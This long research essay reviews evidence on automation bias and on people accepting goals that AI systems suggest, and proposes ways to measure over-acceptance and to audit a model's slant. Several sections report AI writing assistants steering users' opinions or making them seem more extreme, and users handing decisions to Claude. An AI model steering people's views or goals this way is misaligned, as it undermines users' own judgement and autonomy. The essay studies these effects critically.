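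The clearest sign that people haven't settled on what they want is that similar people name different goals depending on which suggestions they saw. Another sign is that people who readily accept suggestions struggle to fill in a blank box with a goal of their own. Making the box quicker to use would not help them much.

Over-acceptance is also harder to identify when a person has no settled preference. If two different suggestions would each have led her to a goal she sincerely endorsed, accepting either one would not be a clear mistake.

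### Experts and people with something at stake

Many experiments on automation bias pay participants a small sum for work that doesn't matter to them. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined whether this affects the results. Among studies of AI systems that help people analyse data, they counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. In those four, experts did tasks that matched their real work.

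Most of the studies that found the bias were less realistic. In five, paid online workers judged matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In two, people with relevant training did tasks unlike their normal work. In three, experts did realistic tasks, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. These counts add up to ten studies instead of nine, so they are approximate. The studies also differed in difficulty and design, and any of these differences could have affected the results.

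Medical experiments generally support the idea that experience helps people resist wrong suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. But experience did not fully protect the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The most experienced group rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

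Expertise may help less when nothing is at stake. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for an invented student's exercise. Some read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. Each answer was labelled correct or incorrect, so the teachers could easily work out the fair grade.

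When the work deserved an 8 but the suggested grade was 5, the teachers' own grades missed the fair one by an average of 1.38 points if the 5 was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 if it was labeled as AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 22%. The label made no measurable difference when the work deserved only a 2. The researchers attribute most of the increase to teachers' belief in the AI's ability, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers, on average, rated the AI grader's ability below the colleague's. The teachers were experts doing a familiar task, but their grades didn't affect real students.

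People choosing their own goals have something at stake and know things about their lives that no screenshot contains, so they should be better at rejecting unsuitable goals than online workers are at rejecting wrong advice about strangers. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, which fits this expectation. But few people have had as much practice at choosing goals as an experienced radiologist has had at reading scans. The radiologist has read thousands of scans and has often learned later which readings were right, while people rarely find out where a different goal would have led.

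### Which causes researchers have tested on goals

None of these experiments varied one cause at a time while people chose goals for their own work. Lam and colleagues studied such choices but did not separate the causes. The role of each cause in accepting suggested goals is therefore still inferred from other kinds of decisions.

The effects of effort probably carry over to goals, because typing takes longer than clicking no matter what the text is about. Participants in the Poppins laboratory sessions left tools unchanged even though they had said they wanted to change them, which gives some support for this. Defaults probably matter too, but their effects vary too much between settings to predict how large they would be.

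The evidence on unsettled preferences comes from choices with no correct answer, so it is more relevant to goals than the evidence from mazes or emissions tables. The experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues adds support from professional work, although choosing between two statistical methods is a narrower question than what to do with a month. Trust is the least certain explanation, because experiments have produced conflicting results on how quickly a good record changes people's behaviour, even when the suggestions are factual.

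## How to tell over-acceptance from real agreement

A 95% acceptance rate could mean that a system suggests good goals or that its users barely read them. If 95 of 100 suggested goals suit the people who receive them, attentive users will accept those 95 and reject the other five. If only 70 are suitable, users who accept 95 out of habit will produce the same rate, but at least 25 of the goals they accept will be wrong for them.

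Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that, for AI advice in general, counting acceptances doesn't distinguish people who relied on the system from people who already agreed with it. Because a goal has no independent correct answer, a tester must also decide what to check it against.

### What standard to judge a goal by

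Under the definition of over-acceptance, a suggested goal is suitable if the person would endorse it after thinking about it. Nobody can observe this directly, so every test relies on a stand-in, such as a goal the person wrote earlier or a choice they make a few days later. An outside expert's judgment is a poor stand-in. Mary's supervisor, for example, may know what her paper needs without knowing how she wants to spend her week.

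For advice that has no correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose counting it as overreliance when someone relied on a language model and did not get the result they wanted. This test works for a plan, because the person wanted the result before the plan existed. With a suggested goal, it can become circular. If Mary accepts "Enhance technical clarity" and makes every sentence clearer, she has achieved the goal, even if she would rather have repaired her argument. A fair test would have to use something the suggestion did not define, such as whether she was glad to have spent the day that way.

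### Planting unsuitable goals

Planting a deliberately unsuitable goal is the strongest test, because the tester knows in advance that the person should reject it. Researchers often test factual output this way. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several examples, including an experiment in which an AI-generated customer profile gave a made-up answer to an unanswerable question, and the researchers checked whether users adopted it.

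The closest model for planted goals is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with a draft based on each plan. One plan contained a wrong step, another lacked an essential step, a third included irrelevant steps, and the other two were sound. The researchers designed the errors to resemble plausible ones an AI system might make after misreading a request, and everyone saw the same plans.

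Participants wrote feedback on each plan and draft, and the researchers compared this feedback by hand with the list of known errors. They counted accepting flawed work as overreliance and rejecting sound work as underreliance. A test needs both flawed and sound plans, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

Each flawed plan in this experiment belonged to a different task and had a different kind of error, so the results cannot show which kind people miss most. Participants also knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus, which may have made them look harder for faults. Because the researchers set the tasks, a plan could be wrong for the task without being wrong for the participant.

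To plant an unsuitable goal, a tester needs to know something about what the person wants. The tester can ask people a few days beforehand what they are working on, what they have finished and what they have ruled out, then write suggestions that conflict with their answers. If Mary says her evaluation section is finished, the tester could plant "Rewrite the evaluation section for clarity". Afterwards, the tester should ask her whether the section really was finished, and drop the planted goal from the count if it wasn't. Asking whether she liked the goal would be less useful, since people tend to defend choices they think they made.

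An easier method is to show people goals that the system inferred for someone else doing similar work, but some of these will suit them by chance. With either method, the result depends on how hard the planted goals are to spot. Absurd goals, like the misprinted figures in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, would make almost any group look careful, so a tester should include subtle ones and report the results for each level of difficulty.

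### Separating discernment from readiness to accept

Suppose a group of users sees 200 goals that fit them and 50 planted goals that don't. They accept 190 of the fitting goals (95%) and 35 of the planted ones (70%). We can then ask both how well the users tell good goals from bad and how ready they are to accept any goal at all.

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people distinguish a signal from noise, provides separate measures of how well people tell good suggestions from bad ones and how readily they accept suggestions overall. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply it to factual advice in *Beyond AI advice*, where they count following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. For goals, a hit is accepting one that fits, and a false alarm is accepting one that researchers planted as a poor fit.

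The theory assumes that the user forms an impression of how well each suggestion fits and accepts it if that impression is above some threshold. It also assumes that impressions of fitting goals form one bell curve, and that impressions of planted goals form another with the same spread but a lower average. On a bell curve, 95% of values lie above the point 1.64 standard deviations below the average. The users accepted 95% of the fitting goals, so their threshold was that far below the average for fitting goals. They accepted 70% of the planted goals, so the same threshold was 0.52 standard deviations below the average for planted goals.

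The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = 1.64 − 0.52 = about 1.1

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity the same way, with zero meaning that a person cannot distinguish signal from noise at all. A value of 1.1 means users have some ability to recognise unsuitable goals, but not much. If they saw a fitting goal next to a planted one and had to pick the better fit, the theory predicts they would choose correctly about 79% of the time.

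The bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −(1.64 + 0.52) / 2 = about −1.1

A bias of zero would mean that users leaned towards neither accepting nor rejecting goals, and a negative value means that they lean towards accepting. At −1.1, the lean is strong, and these users accept many goals that seem fairly poor to them.

Leaning towards acceptance is not always a mistake. If the same users raised their threshold to the midpoint, they would accept only about 14 of the 50 planted goals but reject about 58 of the 200 fitting ones, and their total errors would rise from 45 to about 72. The stricter threshold would be better only if accepting an unsuitable goal did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a fitting one. That may be true of a goal for the month but not of one for the next ten minutes. Berger and colleagues also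 find that leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person.

Low sensitivity and a strong bias also need different remedies. Users with low sensitivity need help seeing what is wrong with a goal, while those with a strong bias may already have doubts and accept anyway. A warning that only makes people more cautious would change their bias but not their sensitivity.

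A sample of 50 planted goals gives only a rough estimate. The true acceptance rate for such goals could plausibly be from 56% to 81%, which would put the sensitivity between about 0.8 and 1.5. Sensitivity also can't be calculated directly from rates of exactly 0% or 100%, because they don't correspond to any point on a bell curve. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on telling AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Group figures can also hide differences between people, since a few users who accept everything can make a careful group look careless.

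### The harm that planted goals can do

Planting goals means deceiving people about their own work. Someone who accepts a bad goal may waste time on it or come to want it, as some people did in the experiments with swapped photographs. A tester should get consent beforehand, stop the system before it acts on a planted goal, and tell people afterwards which goals were planted. Goals about health, money or relationships are too risky to plant.

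People who consent to the test know that some suggestions will be unsuitable, so they probably read all of them more carefully. The test then underestimates how often ordinary users accept bad goals, but this is still better than secretly testing customers.

Noticing errors can also make people less willing to use a system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

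Participants in that experiment saw a summary of the errors, so the result applies mainly to planted goals that people notice or learn about afterwards. Even so, if one in five suggestions in a test is unsuitable, the participants may become more suspicious than users of the real product. Spreading a few planted goals over a longer period would reduce this effect, but a reliable estimate would take longer to get.

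### Recording the person's own goal first

The next strongest test compares the goal someone accepts with one they wrote before seeing any suggestion. A product can collect these comparisons in ordinary use by sometimes asking people to type their own goal first. Medical researchers use a strict version of this test, counting automation bias only when someone judges correctly at first, then receives wrong advice and changes their answer to match it. This excludes people who would have made the same mistake without the advice.

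Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this measure with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with estimates from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one method of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells.

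The experts made 560 judgements with AI and switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of them. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38, so the rate of automation bias was about 7% (38 out of 560). Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

The AI still reduced the experts' average error overall, from about 14 percentage points to 12. For half of the judgements, the experts had only ten seconds per image. This time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement (19 of 280 cases with or without it), but in those cases it increased the average error from about 19 points to 28.

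The 7% figure is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so it is not the chance that an expert gives in to wrong advice. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten sets of data on AI advice and found that when people's first answer was right and the AI disagreed, they gave in about 20% of the time. Such cases made up only 13% of the total, so giving in would account for less than 3% of all judgements. A report on suggested goals should give both the rate within these cases and the share of all judgements.

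Some of the 38 reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 24% could easily say 26% two weeks later. The study had no group that judged the images twice without AI, so it couldn't measure how often this happens.

To apply the measure to goals, a tester must replace "correct" with "endorsed after reflection". A person's first goal may have been hasty, so it doesn't automatically qualify. The tester needs three records: the goal the person wrote, the suggestion they accepted, and the one they prefer later when they see both without labels. Suppose Mary wrote "Fix the argument" but accepted "Enhance technical clarity". If she later prefers her own goal, the suggestion replaced a goal she endorsed. If she later prefers the suggestion, it improved on her first idea.

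This takes more of the person's time, and somebody has to decide whether two differently worded goals mean the same thing. Writing a goal first may also change how people respond to the suggestion. In the data Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the AI when it was right switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Someone who has just typed a goal may be similarly reluctant to give it up, so the test could underestimate over-acceptance among people who normally see the suggestion first. A gap of several days, like the one in the pathology study, would reduce this problem, but the person's real goal might change in the meantime.

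### Measuring movement towards a numerical target

When a goal is a number, a tester can measure how far a suggestion moved it. The weight of advice is the distance a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose someone plans to walk 6,000 steps a day, an app suggests 10,000, and they settle on 9,000. They moved 3,000 of the 4,000 steps towards the suggestion, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean they ignored the suggestion, and 1 would mean they adopted it completely. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, but family doctors who received AI estimates of cancer risk moved 54% of the way.

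The formula fails when the first answer equals the advice, because it divides by zero. It can also give values outside 0 to 1. If the walker reacted against the app by choosing 5,000 steps, the weight would be −0.25. Rosbach and colleagues used a modified version that stays between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51. But their version ignores direction, so the walker who chose 5,000 steps would score 0.17, as if the app had slightly persuaded them.

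The formula does not work for goals stated in words, because nobody can subtract "Fix the argument" from "Enhance technical clarity". Even for a step target, the weight shows how much the suggestion influenced someone, but not whether it should have. Moving halfway towards independent advice is often sensible when two people are estimating the same fact, but a step target is partly a choice, so no particular weight is the right one.

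### Showing the suggestion to a random half

A tester can also show a suggestion to a random half of users and ask the other half to write a goal without it. If 75% of those who saw clarity suggested name it as their goal, compared with 30% of the unaided group, the suggestion accounts for the difference of 45 percentage points. The other 30% of those shown the suggestion would have named clarity anyway.

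Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, used a similar design to study writing. They asked 47 people to complete two tasks about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They then compared every text with the suggestion for that task, including texts by people who had never seen it. Those texts showed how much similarity to expect by coincidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in vocabulary averaged 0.108 with a suggestion and 0.093 without, so most of the overlap arose because everyone was writing about the same story.

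The effect was clearer when the suggestion was a complete answer (0.128 compared with 0.104) than when it was an outline (0.087 compared with 0.082, a difference that could be due to chance). But the two kinds of suggestion were used in different tasks, so the task may explain the contrast. A software comparison of the texts' meaning also showed no clear effect. Similarity scores are a rough guide to whether a suggestion influenced a goal written in words, so people should check the matches.

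Random assignment measures influence well, but it does not show which individuals accepted a goal they should have rejected, or whether the influence was harmful. Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and keep "overreliance" for cases where adoption does harm. The method also needs many users, and half of them have to go without a suggestion that might have helped.

### Asking again later and reading the logs

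Asking people about a goal several days after they accepted it takes little effort and gives them time to think. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend delayed follow-up for advice and planning, where the consequences may take days or weeks to appear. A tester could show the person the accepted goal among two or three alternatives, without marking which one the system suggested, and ask which they would choose now. The tester could then ask whether the accepted goal felt like the person's own, perhaps using a psychological ownership scale.

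When people are asked a few days later whether a goal is still their own, a "no" is more informative than a "yes". Someone who rejects the goal has probably found a real problem with it, although they may just be disappointed with how the work went. Someone who still says the goal is their own may have grown used to it, or may overlook the system's influence, as many analysts did in the experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues. People who have lost interest may also ignore the follow-up, which would make the goals look better than they were.

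Logs of edits and decision times take almost no effort to collect and cover every user, but they provide the weakest evidence. A user who accepts three long goals in half a second cannot have read them, but a quick decision about one short, familiar goal may be sound. In the experiment by Welzel and Vincent, the suggestions affected what people wrote but did not reliably change how long they took.

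Edit distance, a common measure of how many changes it takes to turn one text into another, can also mislead. Changing "Expand the evaluation section" to "Cut the evaluation section" replaces one word but reverses the goal, while a complete rewording may leave the goal the same. Logs are most useful for deciding where to run a stronger test, such as on a group of users who almost never change a suggestion.

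### When reflection creates the preference

Most of these tests treat what people say after reflection as evidence of what they wanted. But if people construct preferences when someone asks for them, reflection may create a new goal instead of revealing an old one. Mary might have been content to work on clarity until a tester asked her to think about it, and only then decided that her argument mattered more. If so, it would be odd to call her earlier choice a mistake.

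One reply is that over-acceptance depends on what she would endorse after thinking, rather than on what she wanted beforehand. This works only if different reasonable ways of thinking lead her to the same goal. If she chooses to work on the argument after listing the paper's weaknesses but on clarity after imagining a reader, the tester has no single answer to compare with her original choice.

A tester can estimate how common over-acceptance is by asking people to reflect on their accepted goals in two different ways, several days apart. Rejecting a goal both times counts as over-acceptance, and endorsing it both times counts as agreement. If the answers differ, the tester should record the preference as unsettled and report those cases separately. With 100 accepted goals, the result might be 60 cases of agreement, 15 of over-acceptance and 25 unsettled. Reporting all three is more accurate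 than giving a single error rate, which would be 15% or 40% depending on how the tester counted the unsettled cases.

The objection matters less when a planted goal conflicts with a plain fact, as when the AI suggests rewriting a section that Mary has already submitted. It also matters less in studies that use random assignment, which can show that a suggestion changed people's choices without assuming they already had a settled goal.

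## Checking which goals a model tends to suggest

Readily accepting suggested goals can do harm only where the suggestions differ from what people would have chosen. If the suggestions tend to differ in the same direction, and people accept nearly all of them, their goals will all shift in that direction. A designer therefore needs to know which kinds of goals a model tends to suggest, as well as how often people accept them.

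### Goals that suit a language model

Lam and colleagues worry that accepting inferred objectives could lead people to work only on problems defined well enough for a language model to help with. People might also favor goals that produce something visible over private reflection. If Mary doubts her whole project, she may be best off spending the afternoon on a long walk or a frank talk with a co-author, neither of which gives a model anything to write.

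The objectives that Lam and colleagues publish are consistent with this worry. Poppins suggested "Optimize narrative structure and pacing" to someone writing a short story and "Maintain character and stylistic consistency" to someone translating manga. Both goals would change the text on the screen. But these people had come to the laboratory to work on a piece of writing, so they might have written similar goals themselves. The prompt's comparison with an ideal document could also produce such goals, even if the model had no general tendency to suggest them.

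Nobody has counted how often Poppins suggests each kind of goal, but experiments in which models choose their own goals give some reason to expect a difference. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models a task in which the learner decides what to aim for. People explored gradually, and their approaches varied from person to person. Most of the models either kept using the first solution they found or performed surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model varied little.

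Even a model that knows more about a person may not suggest the goals that person would. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared tasks made up by people with tasks made up by language models. People's tasks reflected their values, and people who were more open to change came up with more novel and fun tasks. The models' tasks differed from people's even when the prompt included a personal profile.

In both studies the models took the place of people instead of making suggestions that someone could refuse. Molinaro and colleagues note that their findings still need confirmation in applied settings, and newer models may behave differently. The results make it plausible that models favour some goals when they suggest them, but they don't show that models favour documents.

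### Whether seeing the objective protects people

Lam and colleagues reply that showing an objective exposes a bias that models already have and lets people override it. Experiments with writing assistants strongly support the claim that hidden slants already influence people, but offer much less support for the hope that people will correct a slant in something they can see and edit.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the now outdated GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling participants, the researchers had set the assistant to suggest arguments in favor of social media to one group and arguments against it to the other.

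People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted it by 0.19 in the other direction. These shifts in opinion are small, and the survey came too soon after the writing to show whether they lasted.

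The assistant also influenced what people wrote when they spent four to six minutes on their posts, so haste explains only part of its effect. Most people did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those who probably agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed.

Mor Naaman, who worked on that experiment, later found with Williams-Ceci and other colleagues that people can be influenced by suggestions they never accept. In two experiments described in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and standardised testing. Those who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, including those who used none of the suggestions. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did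 not stop the influence. If goals work the same way, Mary could reject "Enhance technical clarity" and still write a goal closer to it than she otherwise would have.

The researchers in these experiments slanted the assistants on purpose. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models without telling them to take a side. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs giving their opinion on three political proposals. For each proposal, a model drafted another paragraph from the person's rating, notes or full text, and the person edited the draft until it reflected their opinion.

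A separate group of 10,017 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which. The AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. They also made writers seem more alike on most of the 29 qualities that readers rated. Writers generally disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. Yet they edited only 23% of the drafts, preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, and said about half the time that it expressed their opinion better.

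The researchers then tested warnings on 669 new writers. Some saw a notice saying "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme" before editing and again before choosing. None of the warnings reliably changed how often writers edited or preferred the drafts. The study measured how readers saw the writers, so it doesn't show whether the writers' own opinions changed.

Being able to change a suggestion may make people more comfortable accepting it. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a participant who used an opinionated assistant said they felt no pressure because they could always change the text, adding "I have my free will, I hope". Another recognised that their writing had moved away from their original position but didn't mind, because they had been free to reject the suggestions.

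None of these assistants displayed its objective. A label reading "Argue that social media is good for society" would probably have alerted more people than the suggestions did, so the reply by Lam and colleagues is somewhat persuasive when the slant is obvious. It is less persuasive when the slant appears only across many users. Mary sees one sensible goal about clarity, but she can't see that the system also gave most other people, including many who wanted something else, the goal of improving a document.

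### When people ask the model to decide

Some people ask an AI system what they should want or do, which gives any slant in its answers more influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, from one week in December 2025. They filtered out less relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and used a language model to rate how far the rest could undermine a person's judgement. One measure covered handing over value judgements ("tell me if I'm a good person"), and another covered handing over decisions or actions that involve personal values.

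Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What the user handed over | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 conversations | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A moderate rating for decisions meant the user regularly handed over significant but isolated choices, and a severe rating meant they did so with many choices across different parts of life. Personal topics had much higher rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one of three measures, the third being distorted beliefs, compared with below 1% of conversations about software development.

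These ratings describe a risk, not confirmed harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. For example, some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret following advice don't always return to say so. The researchers also looked at each conversation in isolation, and their results may not apply to other companies' assistants.

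In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share fell below average when the conversation showed that the person had acted against their values or made a judgement that was not really theirs. People who leave ratings may not be typical, but the pattern suggests that training a goal-suggesting system on immediate approval could reward it for taking decisions away from users, who may approve before they have had time to regret the outcome.

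The study did not record which goals Claude recommended, so it can't show whether Claude favours documents over reflection. But it suggests that an audit of recommended goals should cover relationships and health as well as office work.

### Comparing suggestions with people's own goals

A tester can detect a slant by comparing many of a model's suggestions with the goals people write for themselves in the same situations. Röttger and colleagues used this approach for opinions, collecting each person's own paragraph before showing them a draft. An audit of suggested goals can likewise collect people's own goals before showing them the model's.

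The tester first collects situations from a broad range of consenting users, ideally one per person. These should include moments when nobody would think of asking an AI system for help. If the sample contains only tasks that suit AI, as it mostly did in the Poppins experiments, the tester can't tell whether the system steers people towards such tasks.

Each person then writes a goal before seeing any suggestion. People asked "What would you like help with?" tend to name goals that a model can assist with, whereas people asked "What do you most want to achieve this afternoon?" may also name a walk or a difficult phone call.

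Next, the tester runs the system several times on each of the same situations to see how much its suggestions vary. If the product displays three goals, the tester should record all three, because people may choose the one that differs from the others.

At least two people then sort the goals into categories the tester defined in advance. One useful distinction is whether a goal ends in a document, a decision, a conversation, new understanding or rest. Another is whether an AI system could do most of the work.

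The sorters should not know who wrote each goal, but the style may reveal it. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), a language model scored 1,410 goals on five standard criteria, such as being specific, measurable and time-bound. AI-written goals averaged 4.69, compared with 3.70 for goals people wrote themselves, and their scores varied far less (a standard deviation of 0.14 compared with 0.60). The tester should rewrite every goal in the same plain form before sorting, so that "Finish a 500-word draft by 4 p.m." becomes "Write a draft". A language model can help sort the goals, but people should check a sample, because the model could have the same slant that the audit is meant to detect.

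In an invented audit of 200 people, the system makes one suggestion to each. The table shows how many of the suggestions and self-written goals aim at a document:

| | Own goal: a document | Own goal: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion: a document | 110 | 60 | 170 |
| Suggestion: something else | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Documents make up 85% of the suggestions but only 60% of the self-written goals, a gap of 25 percentage points. With a sample of this size, the true gap could plausibly be about 18 to 32 points. The people most affected would be the 80 who wanted something other than a document, 60 of whom received a suggestion to produce one. Comparing each person's own goal with the suggestion they received is worthwhile even when the totals match, because a system could suggest the right overall mix of goals to the wrong people.

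The effect on what people end up doing also depends on how often they accept:

shift = acceptance rate × (share among suggestions − share among self-written goals)

At the 97.8% acceptance rate from the Poppins experiment, the share of people working on a document would rise from 60% to about 84%. At 50% acceptance, it would rise to about 72%.

This formula assumes that people are equally likely to accept any kind of suggested goal, whether or not it matches what they wanted, and that those who reject a suggestion return to their own goal. If people instead accepted only suggestions of the same kind as their own goal, they would accept 130 of the 200, or 65%. The mix of goals would not change, although the formula predicts a shift of 16 points.

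The assumption about who accepts matters much less when nearly everyone accepts. At an acceptance rate of 97.8%, only about four of the 200 people reject their suggestion. Even if all four wanted to do something else and rejected a suggestion to work on a document, the share working on documents would still rise by 23 points.

The assumption that people return to their own goals is also doubtful, since Naaman and his colleagues found that suggestions influenced people who did not use them. Comparing the goals people end up pursuing with and without suggestions would capture this influence.

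The suggestions may be good even if there is a gap, because some of the 60 people who received an unwanted suggestion to produce a document might decide that it was the better idea. If most still prefer their own goal in an unlabelled comparison a few days later, the slant is doing them some harm.

### Reducing a slant

Telling a model to avoid a slant may not be enough. In a further study with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's position. The instruction did not reliably stop the drafts from making people seem more extreme. The researchers had more success generating several drafts and selecting one with a model trained on readers' ratings, but writers accepted the selected drafts less often.

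The same trade-off could arise with goals. A system could generate many candidate goals and show three of different kinds, so that Mary sees "Talk to a co-author about whether this section belongs" beside two ways to improve the text. If users then accepted fewer suggestions, a team that judged its product by acceptance rate might wrongly undo the change.

### What developers' rules and benchmarks cover

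Some AI companies publish rules about how their models should influence people. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to encourage reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection, which is close to the standard for over-acceptance.

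These rules are easier to apply to a single conversation than to a pattern across thousands. A model can suggest too many documents without having an agenda, and each suggestion may look helpful on its own. A company would still need something like the audit above to check whether its model follows the spirit of these rules.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six related behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, with 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. One language model wrote the requests and another graded the answers.

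The test most relevant to suggested goals measured whether models respect unusual values. A simulated user cared strongly about something odd, such as palindromes, and had to choose between that and an ordinary benefit, such as money. Models lost points for steering the user towards the ordinary benefit. Scores averaged 42.1%, ranging from 25.1% for Anthropic's models to 56.2% for Meta's.

In another test, the user asked the model to make an important life decision and promised to act on the answer. Models scored well if they left the decision to the user. The average score was 39.2%, and the typical answer expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models scored highest, at 59.5%, and xAI's lowest, at 17.8%. A company's models can therefore be comparatively good at leaving decisions to users and still push users towards conventional aims.

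All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The test of unusual values also penalises some advice that a sensible friend might give, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the results as a leaderboard. Each test was a single request and reply, and none involved inferring a goal from someone's work.

A designer could adapt the test of unusual values to a system that suggests goals by including users whose aims are clear but produce nothing visible. For example, Mary might write in her notes that she wants to spend the week reading, with no summary at the end. If the system keeps suggesting that she write one, it is replacing her aim with a goal that suits the model better.

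## Deciding whether the person or the AI writes the goal

An audit can reveal a slant in a model's suggestions, but a designer can also have the model suggest less. The three main options are for the AI to write the goal for the person to accept, as Poppins does, to offer examples and leave the writing to the person, or to comment on a draft the person has written.

Who writes the goal affects whether people notice when it is unsuitable and whether they start working on it when it is suitable.

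### Good form and ownership

Much advice about goals comes from goal-setting theory, which the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed. According to the theory, specific, challenging goals improve performance by directing attention and sustaining effort, as long as people are committed to the goal, can reach it, and get feedback on their progress.

Many managers and coaches use a simpler checklist, the SMART criteria, usually listed as specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. "Send a one-page summary of my argument to two colleagues by Friday" meets these criteria much better than "Improve my writing".

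A goal can meet all five criteria and still be wrong for the person. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity* (Swann, Buchan and colleagues, 2026) also questions the checklist itself. The 1981 article that introduced the checklist cited no theory or evidence, and goal-setting theory recommends challenging goals, not just achievable ones. Swann and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found goals did not need to be specific to increase physical activity. A specific performance target can get in the way of learning when someone is new to a complex task.

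Psychological ownership, the feeling that a goal is one's own, is separate from how well the goal is written. People come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, investing themselves in it and getting to know it well. They do all three when they write a goal, but very little of any when they just click to confirm one that an AI suggested.

### When the AI writes the goal

In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues tested what happens when AI writes people's personal goals. In early 2026, they recruited 470 American adults who had not already made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year. One group then read a short explanation of the SMART criteria and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. The other group received three goals of the same length that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections. They had to retype these word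 for word so that both groups typed a similar amount.

The AI's goals were much better formed. They scored 2.26 standard deviations (*d*) higher on the SMART criteria, and human raters who checked 90 of the goals also found a large gap. But people who received the AI's goals felt less ownership of them than people who wrote their own (an average of 4.19 versus 6.22 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 1.38) and were less committed to them (4.53 versus 6.05, *d* = 1.19). They were also less confident of success, although the researchers had expected clearer goals to make them at least as confident.

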